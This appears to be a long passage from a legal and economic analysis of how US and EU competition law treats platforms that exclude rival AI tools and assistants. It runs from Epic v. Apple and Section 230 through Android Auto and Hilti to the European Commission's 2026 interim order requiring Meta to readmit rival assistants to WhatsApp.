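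Epic did win on one point, Apple's ban on developers telling iPhone users about other ways to pay. The courts found the ban unfair under California's Unfair Competition Law, which can prohibit conduct that the Sherman Act allows. The companies have been fighting over Apple's compliance ever since, and the dispute has now reached the Supreme Court. *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026), a letter to the court from both companies, proposes a timetable that would complete the written arguments by 14 December 2026 and allow a hearing in January 2027. The case is about the order on outside payments, so it is unlikely to change the ruling on security.

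### Section 230

A platform that removes content has a further defence in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that protects online services from many lawsuits over material that other people post. One part bars courts from treating a service as the publisher of such material. Another protects services that in good faith block material they consider violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", and companies that give people the technical means to block it. The law makes exceptions for federal crimes and copyright, among others, but not for civil antitrust claims. In *Marshall's Locksmith v. Google* (2019), a federal appeals court relied on Section 230 to dismiss antitrust and other claims that search engines had profited from listing fraudulent locksmiths.

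In *Enigma v. Malwarebytes* (2019), the Ninth Circuit held two to one that Section 230 does not protect a company that blocks a rival's software for anticompetitive reasons. Both companies sold programs that remove malicious software. Malwarebytes changed its criteria and began to flag Enigma's programs as potentially unwanted, and Malwarebytes users then had trouble installing or running them. Enigma said the purpose was to hurt a competitor.

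This is close to what an AI company would allege against a platform that called its agent unsafe. But *Enigma* only removes a defence, so the AI company would still have to prove that the platform broke a law. Enigma sued mainly over false advertising, and in 2023 the same court held that labels such as "malicious" and "threat" could be factual claims that Enigma was entitled to challenge. A platform that attaches a false security warning to a rival agent may therefore be easier to sue than one that silently blocks it.

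*Enigma* also leaves the first part of Section 230 intact. The Ninth Circuit said in *Fyk v. Facebook* (2020) that a platform's motives don't matter under that part, so a video site that removed clips made with a rival's generator could rely on it. The defence would suit a platform much less well if it cut off an AI agent's connection, because the agent's maker would be complaining about lost access to a service, not a removed post.

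### The First Amendment

Platform owners can also argue that their rules are a form of speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered laws in Florida and Texas that limited how large social networks could remove or demote posts. A majority said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards, much as a newspaper does when it chooses articles. The court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered.

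A video site that removes synthetic clips because it considers them worthless would have a good argument under *Moody*. An online shop that stops an AI agent from pressing the "buy" button expresses very little. Rankings and recommendations fall between these two cases, and the court did not decide whether the Constitution protects feeds that respond only to how users behave. Justice Amy Coney Barrett also questioned whether a platform expresses anything when it lets an AI system decide what to remove.

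The First Amendment has never exempted publishers from competition law. In 1945 the Supreme Court ruled against the Associated Press, a news agency whose rules helped member newspapers keep their local competitors out. In 1951 it ruled against the *Lorain Journal*, an Ohio newspaper that refused advertisements from businesses that also advertised on a local radio station. *Moody v. NetChoice* concerned laws meant to change the mix of opinions on a platform, not to protect competition. The ruling is more likely to limit what a court can order in an antitrust case than to block the case. An order to let in a rival's listing tool raises few First Amendment problems, but an order telling YouTube which videos to recommend would raise serious ones.

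### The government's case against Apple

In March 2024 the US Justice Department and a group of states sued Apple for monopolising smartphones. They allege that Apple suppressed five technologies that would have made it easier to switch to another phone: super apps, games that run on remote computers, messaging apps, smartwatches and digital wallets. AI tools are not among the five, but Judge Neals, in summarising the allegations, included interactive AI among the services that could run on remote computers and so reduce the need for an expensive phone.

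The US Department of Justice's *First Amended Complaint* (2024) disputes the defence that worked for Apple against Epic, calling privacy and security "an elastic shield" that Apple stretches or contracts to suit its business. It alleges that Apple degraded the security of text messages between iPhones and other phones, took billions of dollars a year to make Google the default search engine when more private ones were available, and enforces its app rules selectively.

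These examples would show that Apple sometimes puts money ahead of privacy, but not that a particular restriction is useless. A company can sell its users' search traffic to Google and still have a sound reason to keep malware out of its store. The complaint is more convincing when an example concerns the same risk as the restriction. Text messaging is the best example, because Apple allegedly defends limits on rival messaging apps on security grounds while leaving messages to Android users less secure.

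Apple says the suit would "degrade the privacy and security benefits of iPhone that customers value" (Dataconomy, 2025). It has also argued that competition law can't require it to open its technology to others on terms they prefer, according to the law firm Mintz (2025).

Judge Neals refused to dismiss the government's case against Apple on 30 June 2025. He held that the refusal-to-deal precedents did not apply because the government challenged restrictions on developers and phone users, not a failure to deal with rival phone makers. That distinction is useful for AI companies. The judge had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true, so he did not decide whether Apple's security reasons are genuine.

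Apple asked for records from 14 federal agencies to show that the government chose iPhones for their privacy and security, according to 9to5Mac's *DOJ fights Apple’s bid for records from 14 federal agencies*. The court official in charge of evidence granted the request and later refused to reconsider that decision. The agencies include the Pentagon and the CIA, according to Law360's *DOJ Can't Get Rethink On Apple Peek Into Fed Phone-Buying*. If the CIA bought iPhones because they are secure, this would support Apple's claim that security attracts customers, but it would do little to show whether a rival smartwatch or digital wallet makes the phone less secure.

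The case may never produce a ruling on the point. Apple made several settlement offers in 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Apple in early settlement talks with US justice department over antitrust case* (2026), and the two sides were in early talks by July. Mendes (2026) reports in *Apple’s antitrust negotiations with the DOJ spark concerns of a weak settlement* that PayPal and Epic are among the developers who fear a settlement would be too weak.

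The Justice Department's monopolization suit against Apple is moving slowly. In September the government and the states opposed Apple's request for more time to gather evidence, calling delay an "acute concern" in a filing quoted in MLex's *Delays in Apple monopolization suit an 'acute concern,' US DOJ, states say* (2026). In late October the two sides were deadlocked over whether Apple must hand over newer documents, according to AppleInsider's *Apple & DOJ antitrust suit reaches impasse over document collection* (2026). The judge's original timetable allowed for a trial in 2027, but MacRumors considered 2028 or later more likely in *DOJ's iPhone Monopoly Case Against Apple Moves Forward* (2025).

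### A marketplace that bans outside AI tools

Suppose the invented marketplace operates in the US. Because of fake listings, its owner changes the terms to ban outside AI tools but exempts its own tool, and the maker of a banned tool sues.

The claim would probably fail first on market power. If the marketplace handles 40% of online sales, a court is unlikely to find the monopoly power that a Section 2 claim requires. The toolmaker could argue that this marketplace is a market of its own because sellers can't easily leave. Epic made a similar argument about the iPhone and lost for lack of evidence. A Section 1 claim might survive with a smaller share, but the toolmaker would still need to show that sellers have few good alternatives.

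Now suppose the share is 70%. The owner will say that it is only refusing to deal with competitors. The toolmaker will reply, as the government did against Apple, that the ban restricts what sellers may do. The owner's method could matter, because a clause in the sellers' contract looks like a restriction on customers, while cutting off the tools' technical connection looks like a refusal to deal, even though the effect is much the same.

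A 2023 federal appeals court ruling favours platform owners. Facebook used to forbid outside apps on its platform from duplicating its main functions. Most US states challenged this policy, but the court rejected their claim, partly because developers remained free to build for other platforms. Makers of listing tools can similarly sell them for use on other marketplaces.

The toolmaker also has to explain how the ban protects or creates a monopoly. Showing that half of the affected sellers switched to the owner's tool is not enough, because those sellers may be a small part of the whole market for AI writing tools. The claim is much stronger if the banned tools also let sellers list the same goods on competing marketplaces, because the ban would then protect the owner's main business from competition, as Microsoft's restrictions protected Windows.

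If the toolmaker gets this far, the owner will present its evidence of the fraud that costs it €2 million a month. After *Epic*, a court would very probably accept that buyers prefer a marketplace with fewer fake listings. The exemption for the owner's tool looks suspicious, but the owner may be able to show that its tool checks each listing against stock records that outsiders can't see.

The toolmaker's last chance is to propose a less restrictive alternative, the step where a well-prepared claim would be most likely to fail. The toolmaker could propose that an independent laboratory certify outside tools. Suppose certification would prevent 90% of the fraud and cost €300,000 a month. Toolmakers could cover that cost by charging each of the 700,000 sellers who use their tools about €0.43 a month, which would avoid Epic's mistake of leaving the payment unexplained. But €200,000 of fraud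 a month would remain, and the owner would argue that 90% is not "virtually as effective" as a ban, a standard for which no court has set a percentage.

The 90% is also only an estimate, and the owner has most of the data needed to check it. The toolmaker would have to obtain the owner's fraud records through the lawsuit and compare listings made with each tool. If the owner's exempted tool produced fake listings as often as the banned ones, the safety justification would probably fail, and the toolmaker would no longer need to prove that certification works.

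## What does European competition law allow?

The maker of an AI tool banned from a platform would often have a better chance of successfully challenging the ban in Europe than in the United States. The toolmaker would not need evidence that the platform owner gave up short-term profit, and the owner would have to prove any safety defence it raised. The toolmaker or a competition authority would still have to show that the owner is dominant and that the ban can harm competition.

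Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits the abuse of a dominant position. It gives four examples of abuse: imposing unfair prices or terms, limiting markets or technical development at consumers' expense, putting some trading partners at a disadvantage by giving them worse conditions for the same transaction, and making customers accept unrelated obligations. The list is not exhaustive, and most disputes about platforms depend on a more general test that the courts have developed.

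### Competition on the merits

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, restated that test in July 2026 in a case about Google's Android phone system. Under its *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber)* (2026), an authority has to prove that a dominant company used means other than "competition on the merits", and that this conduct could make it harder for rivals to enter or stay in a market. Competition on the merits generally means offering lower prices, better quality or more choice. A dominant company may therefore build a better AI assistant, even if doing so drives every weaker one out of the market.

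Google gave phone makers its app store only if they also installed Google Search and the Chrome browser. The CJEU treats this kind of tying as a departure from competition on the merits. Google argued that people could easily download other apps and kept using Google's because they were good. But the Commission had shown that people tend to stick with whatever is already on the phone. The court held that once an authority has established such a bias, the company needs evidence to attribute its success to quality. The maker of a pre-installed AI assistant could face the same difficulty, although building an assistant into one's own phone differs from requiring other phone makers to install it.

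Google also wanted the Commission to test whether an equally efficient rival could have survived, but the CJEU did not require this. It reasoned that an equally efficient rival may never get started in digital markets with high barriers to entry, where a service becomes more useful as more people use it. This helps small AI companies, which can rarely show that they are already as efficient as Google or Meta. A competition authority still needs specific evidence of actual market conditions.

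### Why Google Shopping was abusive

The leading case on self-preferencing concerns Google's price-comparison service. Google showed its own service in boxes with pictures at the top of its search results. Competing services could appear only as plain blue links, and Google's ranking algorithms, including one called Panda, tended to push these down the page. Google did not apply those algorithms to its own service. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for abuse in 13 countries.

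The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2024) upheld the finding of abuse, almost 14 years after the Commission opened the case. The court relied on the fact that Google both promoted its own service and demoted the others. It also relied on three facts about the market. Comparison sites needed the visitors Google sent them. They could not effectively replace those visitors from other sources, such as apps or advertising. People mostly looked at the first three to five results and assumed these were the most relevant.

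The CJEU rejected the idea that a dominant company departs from competition on the merits whenever it treats its own product better, "irrespective of the circumstances of the case". This leaves room for a company to give its own AI assistant a prominent button, for example, if rivals have other good ways to reach users.

The three facts would be hard to establish for a chatbot such as ChatGPT, which many people open directly. They would be much easier to establish for a small AI shopping assistant if most of its users found it through a search engine. The Commission also objected to Google exempting itself from its ranking criteria, not to the criteria themselves. A platform owner that makes rival AI agents pass a security test should therefore expect to be asked for its own agent's results.

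### When must a company let rivals in?

Google's competitors were already on its results page. A company that keeps rivals out altogether has traditionally had more protection, under a 1998 judgment called *Bronner*. Oscar Bronner published a small Austrian newspaper and wanted a much larger publisher to include it in its home-delivery network, for a fee. The CJEU set strict conditions for such a claim:

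- The refusal is likely to eliminate all competition from the company that wants access.
- The owner has no objective justification.
- The facility is indispensable, which means that no actual or potential substitute exists.

Bronner could sell newspapers by post or in shops, so the delivery network was not indispensable. Few AI companies could show that a platform is indispensable either, since nearly all of them have a website where they can reach users. The court was protecting the network owner's property and freedom to choose whom to deal with.

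In *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)*, Schrepel (2026) traces how the CJEU has since narrowed *Bronner*. The conditions don't apply when the owner lets rivals in on unfair terms, as in *TeliaSonera* and *Slovak Telekom*, two cases about telephone companies. The court followed the same reasoning in *Google Shopping*. The *Bronner* conditions also didn't protect Lithuania's state railway, which had removed a stretch of track that it did not own and that public money had paid for. It is unsettled how far this last exception extends. In April 2026 an adviser to the court suggested that *Bronner* could still apply to a publicly funded gas pipeline, and the case was still pending in November.

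The most important change for AI companies came in February 2025 with the *Android Auto* case, named after Google's system for showing phone apps on a car's screen. The energy company Enel's JuicePass app helped drivers find and reserve charging points. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025), Enel asked Google in September 2018 to make the app work with Android Auto. Google replied that it had so far opened the system only to media and messaging apps. When Enel insisted, Google cited security and the cost of developing a new template, the standard design outside developers use to adapt an app to the car screen.

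Italy's competition authority fined Google €102 million in 2021. It had tried to satisfy the *Bronner* test, which requires access to be indispensable. *Android Auto (C-233/23)* (Castillo de la Torre, 2025) recounts that the authority considered access to Android Auto indispensable because drivers had no other safe and convenient way to use the charging app. That reasoning was somewhat weak, since a driver can book a charging point before setting off.

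According to the press release on the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025), refusing an app access to a platform can break competition law even if access is not indispensable, provided the owner built the platform partly for other companies to use. It is enough that access makes the app more attractive to consumers and that the refusal can hinder competition. A refusal can hinder competition even if the excluded company keeps growing or is already large. Enel, the excluded company in this case, ran more than 60% of Italy's charging stations for electric vehicles.

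Which test applies now depends largely on whom the owner built the facility for. These examples apply the judgments to AI tools, and a court could disagree with some of them.

| What the AI company wants | Whom the owner built it for | Likely starting point |
|---|---|---|
| A messaging interface that outside assistants already use | Outside companies | *Android Auto* |
| A private link between a phone's assistant and its calendar, which no outsider has ever used | The owner alone | *Bronner* |
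| Equal treatment on a results page where it already appears | Everyone with a website | *Google Shopping* |
| Entry to a shop's website for an agent that buys things | Shoppers and sellers, but perhaps not their agents | Unclear |

The Commission has relied on *Android Auto* in its case against Meta, which let AI assistants use WhatsApp before banning them (see the next section). The developer of an agent such as Perplexity's Comet would find it harder to make the same argument against Amazon. Amazon built its shop for outside sellers, but it could say that it never invited outside software to do the buying.

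### The exceptions for security and technical limits

*Android Auto* allows a platform owner to refuse an app if no suitable template exists and creating one would compromise the platform's security or integrity, or would be technically impossible. If neither ground applies, the owner must develop the template within a reasonable time and may charge an appropriate fee. The fee should reflect the developer's needs, the actual cost of the work and the owner's right to benefit from it.

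The lack of a template is not enough to justify refusing access, and the cost of making one is mainly a reason to charge for it. If a developer asked a messaging service to give its AI assistant access to all of a user's messages, the service's owner could probably refuse. But the owner might have to offer a safer connection, perhaps one that gives the assistant only the messages the user forwards to it. To refuse this too, the owner would have to show that even the limited connection would be insecure.

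The owner has to prove that these exceptions apply, as it does with any other justification. If it presents solid evidence, the authority may then have to answer it, according to the CJEU in the Android phone case.

In October 2025 Italy's highest administrative court found that Google had not proved its defence. There was no real objective justification for keeping JuicePass out, even allowing for the time needed to develop a template. The exclusion had lasted through 2020 and into 2021, when sales of electric cars were growing fast. However, the court ordered the authority to recalculate the fine using an end date of 5 April 2021, when Google issued the final template (Conventus Law).

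The burden of proof could decide the dispute over the invented marketplace. In the US, the toolmaker had to prove that certification would work almost as well as a ban. In Europe, the owner would have to show that it needs the ban. It would therefore have to explain why preventing the €200,000 of monthly fraud that certification would miss justifies taking away tools that 700,000 sellers use. It might succeed, for example if that fraud cost a few buyers their savings. But if nobody could tell whether certification would work, the doubt would count against the owner.

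The justification for a rule must also cover every case the rule applies to. Google's contracts stopped phone makers that wanted its apps from selling any phone with an incompatible version of Android, including phones without Google's apps. Google said it was protecting compatibility and its reputation. The Commission did not object to compatibility tests for phones that carried Google's apps. For phones without them, the EU's General Court found that Google could protect its reputation by controlling who used the Android name, which would exclude fewer competitors. Google had not offered detailed evidence to the contrary. By the same reasoning, a platform may test the AI agents that connect to it, but it would struggle to justify forbidding a phone maker to install an untested agent on phones that don't use the platform.

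### Nail guns and the safety defence

The classic EU case on safety is about nail guns, which use small explosive cartridges to drive nails into concrete or steel. Hilti, the largest European maker, had patents on the plastic strips that hold the cartridges. It supplied strips to some customers only if they also bought its nails, and it refused to honour the guarantee on guns used with other companies' nails. Two British nail makers complained, and the Commission fined Hilti 6 million ECU, the euro's predecessor.

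Hilti replied that the rivals' nails were dangerous. It submitted laboratory reports on corrosion and brittleness, and legal opinions that it had a duty to protect users. But the Commission pointed out that Hilti had never raised the supposed danger with the rivals, had not properly warned its customers and had told its sales staff not to put criticisms of the nails in writing.

The judges based their decision on a different omission, Hilti's failure to ask the UK authorities for a ruling on the nails. In *Hilti AG v Commission of the European Communities* (1991), the Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, observed that the UK had laws against dangerous products and authorities to enforce them. Those authorities could have banned the nails if they had agreed with Hilti, and Hilti would have had trouble repeating its accusations if they had disagreed. The court said it was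 "clearly not the task" of a dominant company to remove products that it considered dangerous, "rightly or wrongly". Hilti's appeal failed in 1994.

This reasoning applies fairly easily to AI risks that an authority already handles. If an assistant leaks private messages, a platform owner can report it to a data protection authority. An owner that permanently bans the assistant without reporting it closely resembles Hilti. A temporary suspension is easier to defend, because an investigation can take a year and an assistant can leak many messages within hours.

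If no authority has set a standard for how well a shopping agent must resist instructions hidden in a web page, the owner has nobody to ask, and the fact that decided *Hilti* is missing. Applying the judgment anyway would stop the owner from acting and leave users without protection. *Android Auto* also supports letting the owner act, because the CJEU accepted security as a reason to refuse access without requiring the owner to consult an authority first.

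The risk from a bad agent on a messaging service also gives the service's owner a better reason to act on its own than Hilti had. A bad nail endangers people on the building site where someone chose to use it, but a bad agent may endanger people who have never heard of it, and the service's owner may be the only one able to stop it quickly.

But the suspicion behind *Hilti*, that a company is a poor judge of whether its competitors are safe, is stronger when nobody else is checking. No EU court appears to have decided how the judgment applies where there is no public standard. The most sensible reading is probably that the owner may act but needs more evidence. It should be able to demonstrate the attack, show that its own agent resists it and explain why a narrower restriction would fail. It should also reconsider the rule once an authority sets a standard.

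Hilti could use a narrower restriction even for its patented strips. The UK's patent office approved a clause requiring rivals that made the strips under licence to take all reasonable precautions to make them safe, according to a footnote in the European Commission's decision (1987). A platform could put a similar clause in its contract with an AI developer, though the clause would be less useful if the developer didn't know how to comply.

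*Hilti* also weakens the argument that a platform can ban other companies' agents because customers will blame or sue the platform when those agents make mistakes. The court held that a dominant company's interpretation of product-liability law cannot override the competition rules. So Amazon's worry about complaints over Comet would be a good reason to warn its customers, but would not by itself justify a ban in the EU.

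### Companies that both regulate and compete

Before its 2023 judgment on football's governing bodies, the CJEU decided a similar case about motorcycle racing in 2008. In Greece, nobody could hold a motorcycle race without the consent of ELPA, a motoring club that also organised races and made money from them. A non-profit group called MOTOE applied for consent, did not get it and sued the Greek state. The CJEU held that a country may not give a competitor this power without limits, obligations and some form of review. MOTOE did not have to prove that ELPA had refused it for selfish reasons.

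In 2021, 12 leading football clubs announced a Super League, and the governing bodies FIFA and UEFA threatened to punish clubs and players that took part. In *European Superleague Company* (2023), the CJEU held that FIFA and UEFA abused their dominance by requiring prior approval for new competitions without criteria and procedures to ensure that they used this power in a transparent, objective, non-discriminatory and proportionate way. The court did not say that they had to approve the Super League.

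*MOTOE* does not cover an ordinary platform owner, because ELPA got its power from the state. The Super League judgment comes much closer to covering one, because FIFA and UEFA are private associations, as Lawyers Week notes, and the court stated its principle broadly. According to The 42 (2023), the principle covers a dominant undertaking that can decide how potential competitors enter the market. The Commission's guidelines also apply the principle outside sport.

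However, Apple owns the App Store, whereas FIFA doesn't own football. *Bronner* protects an owner's freedom to keep its property to itself, and no EU court appears to have applied the four criteria to an app store or a similar private platform. The criteria probably apply when a dominant owner has opened its platform to outsiders and approves them one by one, but probably not when it has never let anyone in.

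Weatherill (2024), a professor of EU law at Oxford, thinks UEFA is allowed to defend the European model of sport, in which competitions are open, but not to protect its monopoly over competitions that follow the model. This distinction works well for platforms too. An app store could require AI agents to be safe, but it could not reserve the market for safe agents to itself.

Apple's treatment of AI coding apps shows what the criteria would add. Apple publishes its rule on unreviewed code, so the rule is nominally transparent. But Apple responded differently to Replit and Anything, so a developer could not have worked out from the rule what Apple would allow, unless Apple had found some other fault with Anything. National authorities have made a related complaint about Apple's privacy prompts on iPhones, which a later section discusses.

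### Are the tests too loose?

In the Shopping case, Google argued that the court was judging Google's conduct by its results. It said the three facts about search traffic explained why favouring its own service hurt competitors, but not why doing so was improper. An industry association that supported Google complained that companies could not know in advance what was legal. The CJEU answered that nobody can judge conduct apart from the market where it takes place.

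The law has to consider the market, because the same box at the top of a page may be harmless on a minor search engine and ruinous for rivals on Google. But the court gave no figure for how much traffic a rival must depend on, or how hard that traffic must be to replace. This vagueness could do some harm in safety cases if a company's lawyers advise it not to block a dangerous agent until they are sure that doing so is legal. However, the law firm Ashurst points out in *Does the Essential Facilities Doctrine stand after the Android Auto ruling?* that an authority must still show that a refusal can harm competition, not just that a company was refused access.

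Critics of *Android Auto* worry more about incentives. Clifford Chance's *EU's Highest Court in Android Auto* (2025) emphasises that a dominant platform may now have to build a connection that doesn't yet exist. Google objected that it should choose which features to develop based on users' demand, not requests from particular companies. It said the feature Enel wanted was relevant to only 0.04% of cars when Enel first asked (Reuters, 2025). This is a fair complaint about engineers' time, though the number of electric cars was about to rise quickly and Google did eventually build the template.

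The larger danger is that companies will stop opening their platforms. Suppose a messaging service expects to gain €5 million by letting in outside AI assistants. It also sees a 30% chance that it will later launch its own assistant and want to remove the others, and having to keep them would then cost it €20 million. The expected cost of €6 million exceeds the gain, so the service stays closed, a choice *Bronner* would protect, and users never get the outside assistants.

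The CJEU reasons that the need to preserve incentives does not justify the strict *Bronner* conditions when the owner built the platform for others to use. This is persuasive for an existing platform, whose owner chose to open it and presumably benefited, but less so for a future one, whose owner can consider the judgment before deciding whether to build or open it. However, the fear of being excluded also discourages outside developers.

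A fee could reconcile the two. If the messaging service could recover half of its €20 million loss by charging the assistants, its expected cost would fall to €3 million and opening up would be worthwhile again. But the CJEU referred to "appropriate financial consideration" without specifying how high the fee may be.

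## What happened when Meta barred rival AI assistants from WhatsApp?

In March 2026, Meta replaced its ban on rival AI assistants in WhatsApp with a fee for every message they sent. The European Commission found that the fee kept rivals out as effectively as the ban had, and in June it ordered Meta to readmit them for free. All of the Commission's findings are provisional while it investigates whether Meta broke the law, and Meta has appealed against the order.

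### From open access to a ban

Companies reach WhatsApp users through the WhatsApp for Business API, which connects a company's own systems to the app. An airline might use it to send boarding passes and answer questions about luggage. Meta opened the API to businesses of all sizes in May 2022, and AI companies also used it to offer chatbots that users could message like any other contact.

Luzia launched on WhatsApp in April 2023, followed by Microsoft's Copilot in autumn 2024, ChatGPT in December 2024 and Perplexity in April 2025, according to Schrepel, who quotes the Commission's decision at length. From November 2024, Meta counted the assistants' replies to users' questions as "service messages", which were free. *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU’s Competition Law* (Kirkwood, 2026) says OpenAI reported that 50 million people were using ChatGPT through WhatsApp.

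Meta had meanwhile built its own assistant, Meta AI, into WhatsApp. In July 2025 Italy's competition authority opened a tying case, alleging that Meta had imposed the assistant on people who had not asked for it and was steering WhatsApp's users into a new market. Rival assistants could still use WhatsApp's business interface then.

On 15 October 2025 Meta changed its terms to exclude "providers and developers of artificial intelligence or machine learning technologies", as quoted in escadas's competition law blog post *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*. Companies could still use AI for secondary tasks such as customer support. The ban applied immediately to assistants new to WhatsApp and from 15 January 2026 to those already there. OpenAI and Microsoft said they would withdraw their chatbots.

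The Italian authority added the new terms to its case on 25 November and imposed interim measures in December, which kept rival assistants available to Italy's 37 million WhatsApp users. It had also proposed to stop Meta from making its own assistant more prominent in the app at rivals' expense. Brazil's competition authority opened its own case. Kirkwood reports that by early February 2026 it had secured an exemption from the ban, which let people in Brazil keep using other chatbots.

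### From the ban to a fee

The Commission opened its investigation on 4 December 2025. On 9 February 2026 it sent Meta a statement of objections, which formally sets out the case a company has to answer, and warned that it might impose interim measures. The statement covered the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) except Italy, which already had its own measures.

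Meta replied on 2 March and two days later replaced the ban with a fee. The Commission sent further objections on 15 April and extended its case to Italy, according to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants* (2026). After a hearing on 5 May, Meta offered free access for one month from 13 May while the two sides discussed commitments, which are binding promises that can end a case.

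The Commission issued its order on 9 June, a few days before the free month was due to end. It gave Meta five working days to restore the terms that had applied before 15 October 2025, including free replies. The order lasts until the Commission finishes its investigation or until June 2029, whichever comes first. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover until it complies.

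The order leaves Meta AI's placement in WhatsApp unchanged. Users can start a conversation with Meta's assistant from several places in the app, but they have to find ChatGPT or Luzia and add it as a contact. Rivals have therefore regained access but not equal prominence, and the Italian authority's original concern was closer to prominence than to access.

### What the Commission has to show for a temporary order

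The EU courts recognised the Commission's power to impose interim measures in 1980. Under the current law, Regulation 1/2003, the Commission must find a prima facie ("at first sight") infringement and show an urgent need to act because of a risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition, not just to one company. Kirkwood, citing the lawyer Brian Cullen, adds that the measures must be proportionate, which involves weighing the interests on each side.

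The Commission has rarely tried to meet these conditions. Its order against Meta is only the second under this regulation and came almost seven years after the first, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, called the Broadcom order "a sign of things to come" and did not expect to wait another 18 years for the next, according to Houthoff's *A rare show of force* (2026).

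Several people interviewed for a study commissioned by the Commission, including one of its own case managers, thought the standard of serious and irreparable harm was too hard to meet. National authorities face a lower threshold, which helps to explain why Italy acted about six months before the Commission did.

### Why the Commission saw a likely abuse

The Commission first provisionally found that Meta was dominant in messaging. According to Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants*, the Commission relied on WhatsApp's large number of European users and on network effects, which make a messaging app more useful as more people join it. Someone who dislikes WhatsApp can install a different app in a minute, but their family and the parents' group at the local school will still be on WhatsApp.

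The choice of legal test was harder. The Commission held that the strict *Bronner* test, which would have required WhatsApp to be indispensable to AI assistants, did not apply. It relied instead on *Android Auto*, because Meta had developed the business interface for third parties and kept it open to them "at least from May 2022 until the Policy Change".

The Commission therefore asked only whether Meta had departed from competition on the merits and whether its conduct could exclude rivals. It stated that "access does not need to be indispensable". Before the Commission published its reasoning in October 2026, Steptoe had expected indispensability to be one of the decisive questions in the main investigation. It may still become one if the EU courts decide that the Commission chose the wrong test.

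Meta could object that it built the interface for airlines and shops, not for chatbots. *Android Auto* makes this a weak objection, because Google had not opened its car system to charging apps either. Meta's position is weaker than Google's was, because several AI assistants had already used its interface, one for two and a half years before the ban.

The Commission also dismissed the argument that a duty to share discourages investment. It reasoned that Meta "has already made the business and investment decision to grant access", and that a dominant company that had voluntarily opened such a platform could not later argue that access would weaken its incentives to invest.

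This argument is convincing for the money Meta spent before 2022. It is less convincing for future spending, because an assistant that grows from one million users to ten million will send many more messages, and Meta will have to carry them. A company that can't charge for extra traffic has little reason to add capacity for it. A fee based on the cost of carrying the messages would address this problem, but Meta's fee doesn't seem to have been based on that cost.

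### What the fee would cost an assistant

Meta charged between €0.0490 and €0.1323 a message, depending on the recipient's country. An AI company would struggle to recover these fees, because people send an assistant one question after another and most of the answers bring in no money. A travel agent who earned €100 from a booking, by contrast, could easily afford 20 messages even at the highest price.

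An assistant that sends a user 20 replies a day sends 600 in 30 days. This costs the assistant's maker €29.40 at the lowest rate (600 × €0.0490) and €79.38 at the highest (600 × €0.1323).

| Replies a user receives each day | Fee for 30 days at the lowest rate | Fee for 30 days at the highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €1.47 | €3.97 |
| 10 | €14.70 | €39.69 |
| 20 | €29.40 | €79.38 |
| 50 | €73.50 | €198.45 |

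The maker also has to pay for running the AI model, and it may collect nothing from people who use a free version. If one user in 20 paid for a subscription and everyone received 20 replies a day, each subscription would have to cover 20 people's fees, or between €588 and about €1,588 a month. If advertising brought in €2 a month per user, it would cover only 40 messages per user at the lowest rate and 15 at the highest.

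A rival assistant could ration its answers or combine several in one long message, but it would then be less pleasant to use than Meta AI. Even if Meta had charged its own assistant the same fee, the money would only have moved from one part of the company to another.

The Commission concluded that the fee was "equivalent to a refusal to provide access". Ribera said it was too high for competitors to sustain. The arithmetic supports this for any assistant that people use often and mostly for free. A specialised service whose users ask two or three valuable questions a month might be able to afford the fee, but the Commission's case is about general-purpose assistants, which people use for many small tasks.

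As the economics section explained, a platform owner that wants to make money from rival tools should charge a fee they can afford. A fee that drives nearly all of them away earns almost nothing, so Meta probably either wanted to keep them out or badly misjudged what they could pay. It is also possible that carrying the messages really is that expensive. Meta appears not to have published its costs, so outsiders cannot check, but it had carried the same messages for free for almost a year.

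### Why the Commission did not wait

Commission investigations of this type last almost four years on average, according to a study Kirkwood cites. A developer whose assistant lost access to WhatsApp in January 2026 might therefore wait until late 2029 for a final decision, and a start-up could easily run out of money before then.

The Commission thinks timing matters because smaller companies can still challenge large ones in AI assistants. Once an early lead in users puts one company far ahead, an order to reopen WhatsApp might come too late to help its competitors. The Italian authority had a similar worry and described the current opportunities to train AI models as "unrepeatable".

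Steptoe notes that the Commission had already taken the view in the Broadcom case that gradual harm can justify interim measures. In the WhatsApp case, the Commission therefore did not have to show that a particular rival was about to collapse, which would have been an implausible claim about OpenAI.

It is difficult to judge how likely this harm was. ChatGPT had a very large following before it joined WhatsApp, so losing access would not have pushed OpenAI out of the market. The argument is stronger for Luzia and Poke, which are much less well known and gain more from being in an app that people already open every day. But nobody has published figures showing how many of their users came through WhatsApp or how many they lost after January.

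The order is easier to defend when weighed against the risk of waiting. If the Commission is wrong about Meta, Meta will have lost the fees on some messages it carried. But some rivals might have disappeared if the Commission had waited and its suspicion was right, and a later fine would not have brought them back. Even a moderate risk of that could justify a temporary order, though the order becomes harder to justify the longer it lasts and the more traffic Meta has to carry.

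### How Meta defended itself

UC Today's *The Fight for the AI Layer* reports that Meta said it had not designed the interface for standalone AI assistants. In the proceedings, Meta argued that technical pressures justified excluding them. The argument has some merit, because a million users who each receive 20 replies a day from an assistant generate 20 million messages, far more than a million airline passengers generate by each asking about their luggage once.

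The Commission rejected the argument, and Ribera said Meta had given "no convincing justification" for its changes. She added that the order required no new engineering, since Meta only had to go back to what it had been doing until January.

Meta's own conduct also counts against the capacity explanation. It readmitted the assistants in March on condition that they paid, and offered them a free month in May. Charging a fee is consistent with a shortage of capacity, because a fee can reduce traffic or pay for more servers. But if capacity was the problem, Meta could have started with a moderate fee or a daily message limit, either of which would have been less restrictive than a ban.

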